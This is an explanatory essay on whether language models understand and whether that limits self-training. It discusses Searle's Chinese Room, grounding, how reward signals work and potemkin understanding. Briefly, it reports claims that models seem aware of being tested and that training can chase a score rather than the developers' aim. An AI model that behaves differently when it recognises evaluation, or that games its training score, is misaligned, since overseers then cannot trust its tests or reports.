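# Whether AI systems understand, and whether that limits their ability to teach themselves

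## The two questions and how a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to answer questions, reason and act. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers disagree about whether a language model understands any of what it reads and writes or only reproduces patterns from its training text. They also disagree about self-training, which means training a model on problems, answers or scores that it produced itself. Developers have practical reasons to want self-training to work. In their survey of the field, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out that expert-written training material is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may carry too little information once a model has caught up with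 the people who give it.

The two disputes often meet in a single argument: language models do not understand, and a system that does not understand cannot teach itself.

### The argument in four steps

1. To teach itself, a system must choose useful problems and tell better answers from worse.
2. Choosing useful problems and telling better answers from worse takes understanding.
3. Current language models lack understanding.
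4. Therefore current language models cannot teach themselves far.

A critic can reject any one of the three premises and accept the other two. One objection to premise 1 is that a system may learn from its own attempts while something else sets the problems and marks the work. One objection to premise 2 is that marking is sometimes mechanical. A program can mark code by running it and comparing the result with the expected one, without understanding what the code is for. One objection to premise 3 is that models do understand, at least in part. Refuting a premise defeats this argument, but the conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as a shortage of data about the world. The argument also needs "understanding" to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and people who use it rarely check that.

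Jonathan Ostroff, who writes a blog at York University in Canada, draws a stronger conclusion than step 4. In *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026), he writes that a system's functional information "cannot exceed the initial human input unless a conscious agent intervenes", however many rounds of search or training it goes through. He uses model collapse, in which self-training drives a model to narrow, degenerate or confidently wrong output, as an illustration. He bases the general claim on a "law of conservation of information" from William Dembski, a mathematician best known for defending intelligent design. Dembski imagines a treasure hunter on a large island who has probability *p* of finding the treasure without help. A good map would raise that to *q*, but the probability of finding such a map is at most *p*/*q*. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in ten, the hunter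 finds a good map at most once in 100,000 tries, so the two stages together succeed at most once in a million, no more often than searching without a map. The same limit applies to searching for a guide to the maps.

The arithmetic is correct for a hunter who picks maps blindly, but a learner that makes many attempts and keeps those that pass a check is not picking blindly. Ostroff answers that the knowledge behind the check must come from designers, training data or "other external sources". He concedes a lot with that last phrase, because the result of an experiment is an external source, and it can enter a training loop without any conscious agent stepping in at that point. He also accepts that human supervision is not necessary "for every immediate improvement", only for maintaining the standards of coherence, relevance and truth over time.

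*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, replies more directly. It argues that what a learner gets out of a dataset depends partly on how much computation goes into it. The data processing inequality, a theorem by which no processing of a dataset can add information about whatever the data describe, therefore settles little, even though it is true. If a model writes *n* answers to a question and is then trained on the best one, its single attempts move towards what previously took *n* attempts, although no new fact about the world has come in. Similarly, the rules of chess already contain everything needed for strong play, but finding good moves takes computation. The reply assumes that something can select the best answer, which is the ability premise 1 requires.

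Ostroff argues for premise 3 separately, in a post of 28 July 2026 on the same blog. On ChessBench, a test of how well language models play chess, a version of Claude Opus chose legal moves 8 percent of the time when given only the position and 73 percent of the time when given a list of the legal moves. Ostroff concludes that the models fail to maintain an internal model of the board. He says that Claude wrote the summary he prints in support. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) quotes a more general version of this criticism, made by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, that language models are "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models". A world model is an internal representation of how a subject matter is laid out and behaves. The chess figures are good evidence that one model often failed to work out the legal moves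 from a position, but weaker evidence about understanding in general.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, rejects both premise 3 and the conclusion. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that a mediocre predictor of text can get by with a table of common phrases, which gives "chips" after "fish and", but a very good predictor needs more than that. If the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that has not understood the question will predict badly, so training a network to predict well forces it to understand. Strictly, this argument applies to the best possible predictor and doesn't show how close any actual model comes to it.

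In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) defend a more cautious version. They argue that a simple training goal does not imply simple processing inside the system, just as selection for survival and reproduction produced animals that guard territory and form social bonds. They add that cognitive capacities come in degrees. If so, premise 3 needs rewriting, because self-teaching depends on whether a model understands enough of a particular subject to choose problems and mark answers in it.

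Hinton told Mounk that once reasoning works, "you can generate your own training data". His example is a five-year-old who thinks there must be a biggest number, tries adding one to it, and drops the belief without outside help. Hinton says the approach works very well in "closed worlds" such as chess, Go and mathematics. The restriction matters because an inconsistency shows that some belief or step of reasoning is wrong but not which one, and a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can still be false. A proof can settle a conjecture about numbers, but consistency alone can't establish whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

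Hinton would also dispute Ostroff's condition. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026) reports that he believes current models are already conscious, partly because researchers describe them as aware of being tested. Critics answer that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything, and most of Hinton's field agrees with them. The four-step argument does not mention consciousness, so readers can assess it without deciding whether models are conscious.

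### Prediction, weights and the context window

A language model reads text as tokens, which are strings of characters such as words, word fragments or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts the list layer by layer based on the earlier tokens. The list for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

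Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, so the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The network's weights are the numbers that training changes and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Backpropagation works out, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would reduce the penalty, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. Hinton puts the largest models at about a trillion weights and trillions of training examples. Training on that many examples is possible because nobody has to label them, since every document already contains its own next words.

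The content of the context window does change during use. This is the text that a model can read at one time, including what it has just written. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the usual result, in which a user explains something in one conversation and opens another on the same topic, but the model doesn't remember the first. A product can save notes and paste them into later conversations, but this doesn't change the weights.

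Yang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the model improved". When a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, the answer gets better, but the next user starts from the same weights. The model itself makes a lasting gain only if its weights change. Continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring lasting knowledge and skill as people do, would need a process that keeps turning new experience into weight changes. Steven Byrnes, discussing his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), remarks that in such a set-up the learning would come from the code that assembles data and updates the weights, not from the model's imitation of human text.

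### Fine-tuning and learning from a score

After the first round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen text, such as instructions paired with good responses. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict the next token, so it learns to produce text like the examples.

Reinforcement learning works from a score instead. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, the model answers the same problem several times and the program compares each score with the average. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25, so the program makes the right answers, which score 0.75 above it, more likely and the wrong answers, which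 score 0.25 below it, less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes premise 1 concrete, since the useful problems under this method are those the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The score can come from several places. For early chatbots, people compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, learn partly from tasks where a program can check the final result. Training pushes the model towards a higher score, which may not reflect what the developers wanted. The New Atlantis reports that GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an economics exam before training on human preferences and 77 percent after it, although the two versions did about equally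 well across a broad set of tests.

### Three parts of a training signal

A training signal is whatever determines which outputs training makes more likely. It can be example text, a score or a correct answer. It helps to split the signal into the problem, the attempted answer and the judgement of that answer, because each can come from the learner or from outside.

A pupil practising multiplication sets herself 47 × 36, works out 1,692 and marks it correct. The problem, the answer and the mark all came from her. If she had learned to multiply wrongly, she might well make the same mistake when marking, and an evening of practice would make her faster and more confident with the wrong method. Checking with a calculator would reveal the mistake, even if neither she nor the calculator understood multiplication. The calculator is an external checker, which is a source of correctness outside the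 learner. Running a program, using a proof checker or doing an experiment can serve the same purpose. If the problems came from a textbook with solutions at the back, those solutions would be an answer key, which is the set of known correct answers to the training problems.

| How the pupil works | Problem | Answer | Judgement | Counterpart in training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies worked examples | outside | outside | outside | fine-tuning on expert text |
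| Does textbook sums and looks up the solutions | outside | learner | outside | reinforcement learning with an answer key |
| Does textbook sums and marks them herself | outside | learner | learner | training on the model's own scores |
| Makes up sums and checks them on a calculator | learner | learner | outside | self-made problems with an external checker |
| Makes up sums and marks them herself | learner | learner | learner | self-training with no outside source |

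The pupil in the last row can still check her answer by working the sum another way, as 50 × 36 less 3 × 36, which gives 1,800 − 108 = 1,692. If the two methods disagree, she has caught an error without a calculator. But she has to know that the two methods should agree, and she could make a mistake that affects both. She also has to choose sums she can learn from, because an evening of 2 × 3 would teach her nothing even if she got every answer right.

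What comes from the learner may have come from outside earlier. The pupil can mark because a teacher once taught her, and a model can judge an answer because it trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Ostroff is right about that much, but where a learner's marking skill came from does not settle whether the learner can get beyond what it was given. A single part of the learning process can also combine contributions from the learner and from outside. In Constitutional AI, a method of the AI company Anthropic that The New Atlantis describes, the model criticises and revises its own responses, following principles that people wrote. In a later stage, another AI model, not a person, picks the best output, and this stage also relies on those principles.

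Feedback can carry little information. A tick or a cross carries at most one bit, and *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* notes that a person who picks one response out of 1,024 adds at most ten bits.

This split also helps resolve a disagreement about the word "self". Yang and colleagues call a system self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when separate programs or other models do the judging. By that definition, the pupil with the calculator teaches herself. A defender of premise 1 would say she only partly does, because she doesn't judge which answers are right. Both agree on what happened, so it is more useful to say where each part of the learning came from than to argue over the label.

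### The order of work

A reader can assess a claim that a model understands, or that it can teach itself, by taking the questions below in order. If the claim is only about self-teaching, the reader can start at the fourth step, and can skip the fifth if an external checker did all the judging.

1. Fix what "understands" is to mean for this claim, and decide what result would count against it.
2. Test the model's behaviour with altered versions of familiar questions. The training text may contain the familiar ones along with their answers.
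3. Where researchers have access to the weights, look inside the network for a representation of the subject, and check that the model uses it to produce its answers.
4. Find out whether the weights changed or only the text in the context window. If they changed, write down who or what supplied the problems, the answers and the judgements.
5. If the model did the judging, compare its verdicts with correct answers from an independent source. High agreement between the model and itself proves little.
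6. Measure the gain on tests that the model neither wrote nor marked, and follow it over many rounds of training, because a model can improve in the first few rounds and collapse later.

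## What "understanding" can mean, and which meanings bear on self-teaching

When critics say that a language model lacks understanding, they may mean that it has no mental grasp of what its words are about, that it only repeats stored text, that its words have no connection to the world, or that it cannot apply what it can recite. Some of these defects would spoil the problems, answers and marks that a model produces for its own training, while others could not affect them. The four-step argument works only if there is a single sense of "understanding" in which choosing problems and marking answers require understanding and current models lack it.

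Researchers have not agreed on what "understanding" means. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's 2023 review of the dispute cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51 percent said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49 percent said it could not. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding with different strengths, and that a test designed for people may measure something else in a model.

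### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion from stored information about restaurants.

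Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. People outside hand in a story and questions about it, and they treat what he hands back as answers. He supposes that the rules become so good, and he so practised at following them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

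Keller and Eisenmann's point that cognitive capacities come in degrees would not persuade Searle. He accepts that he understands English well, French less well and German even less, but he says the computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands nothing.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". The best response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* credits to David Cole and Ned Block, is that memorising the program might put two persons in one head. If someone asks in English how tall he is and where he lives,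 the man answers for himself. If someone asks in Chinese, the program produces the answers of somebody with a different history and different opinions. The English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would then not settle whether Chinese is understood, just as a single neuron's ignorance of English doesn't settle whether the brain understands it. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second person is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

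In response to another objection, Searle says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. After that, more humanlike behaviour would not be evidence of a mind. He allows that something other than a brain might understand. He treats whether another material has the same causal powers as an empirical question, but one that we can't answer by asking the system more questions in Chinese.

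### Marking from inside the room

Suppose the people outside use the room for training. They ask it in Chinese for an arithmetic problem, then for an answer, and then whether that answer is right. The request to grade the answer is another question in Chinese, so if the room's replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, its grading is too.

Call the problem *x*, the answer *y*, the mark *r* and the current weights *w*. The training program computes the change in the weights from these four things:

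Δ*w* = *F*(*w*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

The formula has no term for what went on inside whoever supplied *x*, *y* and *r*. If the room and a fluent speaker produce the same problems, answers and marks with the same probabilities, training on either source has the same effect. The learning could also happen inside the room, because changing weights is arithmetic, and the man in the room could do it by following further English rules for rewriting the numbers in his book.

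A lack of understanding in Searle's sense therefore cannot, by itself, change a training signal, so premise 2 is false if "understanding" has his meaning. This doesn't show that any actual model marks answers well. A native speaker who is bad at algebra will make mistakes when she marks it, and a room that imitates her perfectly will make the same mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies similar reasoning to evolution. If some of our ancestors had behaved exactly like the others without really understanding anything, no predator, mate or fellow tribe member could have told them apart, so natural selection could not have favoured the ones who understood. AI training also selects on output. The article concludes that if systems come to use language as well as people do in every context, "real" understanding in this sense becomes "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant".

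A defender of Searle can reply that people's understanding affects their answers. Searle answers the English question about the hamburger correctly because he knows what hamburgers are, and if he lost that knowledge his answers would go wrong unless something else replaced it. That is true, but in the Chinese case the rulebook replaces it. If the rulebook is poor, the marks will be poor. Anyone with an independent set of correct answers can find that out by checking the marks against them, and knowing that the marker is a program adds nothing to the result.

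### Conscious experience and competence

Searle's later statements of the argument concern consciousness as much as understanding, and many of his critics think consciousness was always the real issue. In principle, either could exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that running a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might have a dog's consciousness without understanding any language.

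It also describes a person who hears the question "what is the sum of 5 and 7" and answers "12", although he consciously experienced a question about 10 and 14. This fanciful case separates experience from competence. A marker should mark his answer right, and a learner who trained on it would learn a true sum. To establish that conscious experience matters to self-teaching, someone would have to show that it contributes something to choosing problems or marking answers that unconscious processing can't.

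### Could a system without understanding behave the same?

The Chinese room argument assumes that the room behaves perfectly. Schank's programs handled a few questions about restaurants, and in 2001 one critic still called a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker science fiction. Perhaps no actual system could answer everything as a speaker would without understanding its answers. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that anything could pass an unrestricted conversational test without drawing on sensory and motor abilities. The philosopher Georges Rey adds that a sealed room is certainly not equivalent to a Chinese speaker who looks around and acts.

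If they are right, a system without understanding will eventually produce wrong answers and wrong marks, which makes premise 2 plausible again. But "understanding" now has a different meaning. Harnad expects the errors to come from a missing connection to the world, and researchers can look for those errors and try to supply the connection. Searle thinks the system would still lack understanding even with that connection. An argument that relies on Searle for certainty about premise 3 and on Harnad for support for premise 2 therefore uses "understanding" in two senses, which the four-step argument has to avoid.

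Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* also offers a counterexample in principle to the claim that good behaviour needs understanding. The paper argues against the view that intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that stores every possible sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds those that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine answers everything sensibly just by searching a list. Block concludes that intelligence depends on the kind of processing that produces the behaviour. He doesn't require that processing to be human, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently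 from ours.

Block compares the machine's intelligence to that of a toaster. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) disputes this. Someone could start with a program that models a human mind, work out mechanically in advance what it would say at every point in every possible conversation, and store the results. The stored version would behave exactly like the original, so McDermott sees no reason to grant mental states to the original but deny them to the stored version. His argument assumes that a program can model a mind. Searle would accept that a program can model a mind's behaviour, but not its understanding.

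No such machine could exist. McDermott limits each remark by the judge to 500 characters. Even with an alphabet of only 30 characters, the judge could open the conversation in 30⁵⁰⁰ ways, and the machine needs a reply to each, including the nonsense. That is more than 10⁷³⁸ openings, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The full list is too large to exist, but if it did, it could mark a self-teaching system's answers for an hour as well as the people or program that supplied its entries. All the judgement in those marks would come from them. A list small enough to exist leaves out nearly every question and can't mark a problem that isn't on it. So a system that only retrieves stored answers will fail to mark new problems, and researchers can detect this by giving it some.

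### Parrots and general methods

The best-known label for a system that only recombines stored text is "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied to language models in a 2021 paper. They meant that a model stitches together word sequences from its training text, according to how probable each combination is, without any reference to meaning. The claim about meaning belongs with the question of grounding. As for how models produce text, Durt points out in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that repeating fragments doesn't by itself explain how a model produces a reply that fits the prompt.

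Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, sets consciousness aside and treats calling a model a "parrot" or a "look-up table" as a prediction that it will do badly on material unlike its training text. He describes two pieces of evidence against the strongest version of that prediction. Google researchers trained a language model further on technical writing until it solved about half the problems in a hard mathematics test. They found no trace in the training data of the 100 problems on which it did best, and its results did not get worse when they changed the wording or numbers of problems.

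In the other experiment, which Grunewald reports from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a tiny network learned addition that starts again from zero at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It soon answered its training sums almost perfectly but still failed on sums it had not seen. After much more training on the same sums, its error on the unseen ones also fell to nearly zero. The researchers examined the network and found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. If 113 steps make one full turn of a circle, then turning by 100 steps and another 50 ends at step 37.

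Both versions of that network would have got full marks on the training sums, but only the later one could have reliably marked new sums. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a general method. It involved a small network and a single task, so it leaves open whether a particular language model has such a method for a particular subject. The answer for one subject, such as addition, may not hold for another, such as chemistry.

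### Grounding in the world

Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they are about, through perception, action or another causal link. Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more symbols.

An obvious remedy is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers this "robot reply" by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some that he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know that, and he still only matches shapes. Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a man inside the robot is the wrong kind of causal link between the symbols and the world, and that another kind might work. Tim Crane suggested that a person who had memorised the rules and then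 lived among Chinese speakers would soon work out what the symbols meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Fodor, Crane and Harnad among the defenders of some form of the robot reply. Harnad later added that even a grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding.

Some theories of grounding predict no difference in behaviour. Fred Dretske held that a state has real content only if it has the right history of selection or learning. On his view, a creature assembled by chance when lightning struck a swamp would have no beliefs, even if it matched a living person molecule for molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such states to counterfeit money that is physically identical to real money. The creature would still mark an exam exactly as the person would. If "ungrounded" means only that a system has the wrong history, then the argument about the room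 applies again, and being ungrounded cannot change a training signal.

Other versions treat the world as a source of information that text doesn't fully provide, and these do predict errors. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated one in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and one day starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

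How badly the octopus fails depends on what it has overheard. A language model has read far more than two castaways' messages, including a lot about bears and sticks, and it might well give sound advice. But if the octopus tried to teach itself to give better advice, it could compare its drafts with earlier messages and keep the ones that sounded most like them, but it would never find out whether the weapon worked. For that it would need an external checker, which in this case is the islander's report.

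Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, uses numbers to support the claim that text is too poor a source. TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* summarises his debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. Asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", calling their understanding "superficial" because it has no basis in physical reality. LeCun estimated that a competitive model trains on 30 trillion tokens, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 million bytes a second the optic nerve carries a similar amount of data in that time (16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes).

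The comparison shows that a small child takes in as much raw data as a large model, almost none of it text, but not how much of what the child learns is missing from text. Looking at a wall for two nearly identical moments doubles the byte count but teaches the child almost nothing new, and people have written down much of what they learned by looking. Many current models also train on images, sound and video, so an argument about text alone applies to them only in part.

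According to TeamDay, Brown replied that slow learners can still become highly capable. He pointed out that a cat learns to walk in a week, while a human takes a year. He also cited a Google system that beat all but about a dozen contestants at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on new problems. That result is a strong answer to the claim that models can only repeat, but it is less relevant to LeCun's examples of robots that clean kitchens and cars that learn to drive in 20 hours, because mathematics requires very little contact with the physical world.

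Errors about everyday objects give more direct evidence. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. A later study traced many of these errors to the models' lack of knowledge about the world, since they had never seen a transparent bag. It found that telling the models that the person could see the contents removed many of the errors.

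This supports the view that learning from text leaves gaps, but it also shows that text can fill some of them. If GPT-3.5 had written its own transparent-bag problems and graded its own answers, it would often have rewarded the wrong answer, and training would have made the error more frequent. One sentence of outside information might have prevented that.

### Meaning as relations between words

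Some researchers think meaning can come from within language. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how language models apply this idea. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

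A toy example with invented counts shows the principle. Suppose that in some collection of texts the word "shehnai" occurs near "play" 8 times, near "reed" 5 times and never near "bolt". The counts for "oboe" are 40, 22 and 1, and the counts for "spanner" are 1, 0 and 30. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The cosine is 0.998 for "shehnai" and "oboe" and 0.03 for "shehnai" and "spanner". Someone who had never met the word could guess from this that a shehnai is a wind instrument. A language model learns its lists through prediction rather than by counting neighbours, but it relies on the same regularities.

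The shehnai example comes from Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist whom Durt quotes. Manning says that a person who has held a shehnai has some idea of what the word means, and so does a person who has only heard that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. If meaning consists of a word's network of connections to experiences and other words, then language models learn meanings, at least in part.

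Durt objects that the person who learns from the description already knows what India, oboes and music are. Someone who knew every relation among the words but none of their meanings would be like the person in the Chinese Room. He distinguishes "co-text", the surrounding words, from full context, which includes the situation in which people speak, and he argues that even a baby understands some of its situation before it knows any words. Models have only co-text, so he concludes that they do not understand. But he also concludes that co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because the people who wrote it had that context.

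His conclusion matters more for self-teaching than his verdict on the word "understand". Wherever co-text fully makes up for missing context, the model will mark as well as someone who has the context. The relational account also predicts a specific kind of failure. If every text in the training data described the shehnai as a string instrument, its connections to "string", "bow" and "violin" would be consistent, and a model would mark the statement "the player blows into the shehnai" wrong. The model could never find the mistake by checking words against other words, but anyone who picked up a shehnai would notice it at once.

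### Understanding as a set of abilities

One can also define understanding by what it enables a person or system to do. Schank said that his program understood a story if it could build a linked chain of causes representing what had happened. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt held that settling whether computers understand requires a definition that supplies a test. More recently, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder compared chatbots to people who can make predictions with the equations of quantum mechanics but do not know why the equations are as they are. On an ability account, such people understand quantum mechanics in one respect but not in another, and there is no further fact about whether they "really" understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports all three views.

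The philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of minds includes an ability close to self-teaching. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour shaped by natural selection, and Skinnerian creatures learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures can imagine an action and reject it if they foresee a bad result. Gregorian creatures also use tools made by others, above all language. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use this classification to ask what kind of process produces a language model. They regard training as a very fast form of Darwinian evolution in an environment of text, and they doubt that language models have reached the Popperian stage. Their doubt rests mainly on studies from 2023 and 2024, when reasoning models had barely appeared, and they cite one study with contrary evidence.

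A learner that could reliably predict which of its attempts would fail could grade its own answers and discard the bad ones before any external check. If it predicted poorly, it would discard good answers and train on bad ones. So this ability, unlike understanding in Searle's sense, can change every judgement in a training signal.

The usual objection is that a system can pass a test of an ability without having the ability. Block's machine is the extreme case. Real models also fail to apply concepts after passing tests that would prove a human understood them, and these failures are called potemkins. Some researchers therefore add conditions about what happens inside the system. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, for example, do this when they divide understanding into tiers.

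An ability account also changes what the four-step argument has to prove. If understanding a subject includes being able to choose useful problems in it and tell better answers from worse, then premise 2 is true by definition. The argument then depends on premise 3, which becomes the claim that current models can't do these things well enough. Establishing that claim requires measuring models' performance in each subject, because it can't be inferred from how they work or what they learned from. The two abilities need separate measurements, since a model could be good at marking algebra and bad at inventing algebra problems worth solving. A model's own account of what it understands can't replace these measurements. Asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, ChatGPT answered that it did, but it agreed that it didn't truly understand meaning after the questioner brought up Searle's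 argument.

### Meanings, tests and consequences

| What "understanding" means | What would count as evidence | What its absence does to self-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A mental grasp of meaning that no program can supply by itself | Facts about what kind of system it is; no behaviour would count | Nothing by itself, because the problems, answers and marks can be the same without it |
| Conscious experience of meaning | No agreed test | Nothing by itself, unless someone shows that marking or choosing problems depends on it |
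| General methods instead of stored answers | Success on problems the training data did not contain, and a general method inside the network | The model cannot reliably mark new problems |
| Grounding, as the right causal history | The history of the system | Nothing by itself, because a perfect duplicate with another history would give the same marks |
| Grounding, as information from the world | Errors about physical situations, and whether extra information removes them | The model rewards plausible falsehoods; an experiment, a sensor or a person's report can correct it |
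| Command of the relations between words | Correct use of a word alongside related words and in new sentences | Marks become confused; even with full command, a consistent falsehood can pass |
| A set of abilities | Separate measurements of each ability, including choosing problems and marking answers | Poor marking rewards wrong answers, and a poor choice of problems leaves little to learn |

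## Testing understanding by behaviour

If understanding is a set of abilities, the obvious way to test for it is an exam, and developers routinely give models school and professional exams written for people. An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, so the examiner has to assume that anyone who answers its questions correctly could also answer most other questions on the subject. That assumption usually holds for people, because people who haven't grasped something tend to go wrong in predictable ways, but it may not hold for language models.

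### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the examiner's assumption formally. Take a concept such as the haiku, a poem whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and let *X* be the set of all texts that bear on it. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each text in *X* the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, which contains *c* and a fairly small number of mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is then a minimal set of texts with this property:

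if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: the correct one, a mistaken 5-8-5 rule, and the belief that any three-line poem qualifies. An examiner shows them a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. Both mistaken groups say yes, so anyone who says no must have the correct rule, which makes this single question a keystone set. Now suppose a model also answers no but would accept a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables, a combination of answers that nobody in the example would give. The model has passed a test that proves understanding in people, yet it has the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call each text it misclassifies a potemkin, after the fake villages of the legend.

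An exam therefore proves that a model understands a concept only if models never misunderstand it in ways that people don't. To test this, the researchers looked for models that pass a keystone and then fail elsewhere.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers chose definitions as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers themselves marked the definitions and judged 94.2 percent correct.

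When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use the concept in three ways. It classified examples, such as pairs of words that might or might not be slant rhymes. It generated examples under constraints, such as a two-player game in which only one player has a dominant strategy. It also edited examples so that they became, or stopped being, instances of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. Psychologists decided by majority vote which biases appeared in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

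| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | about 24% to 33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

In the first row, the researchers doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 corresponds to guessing, since a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 percent of the answers were wrong. They did not double the generation and editing rates, because a model can't produce a valid payoff table by guessing at random. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the results and halves all three columns to undo it. This is a mistake for generation and editing, which were never doubled. GPT-4o's generation rate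 in game theory, for example, was 0.78, or 7 failures in 9 attempts, and halving it would imply 3.5 failures. In the conference version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44, which is a misprint, since the lowest rate for any of the seven models is 0.47. The full version has 0.55.

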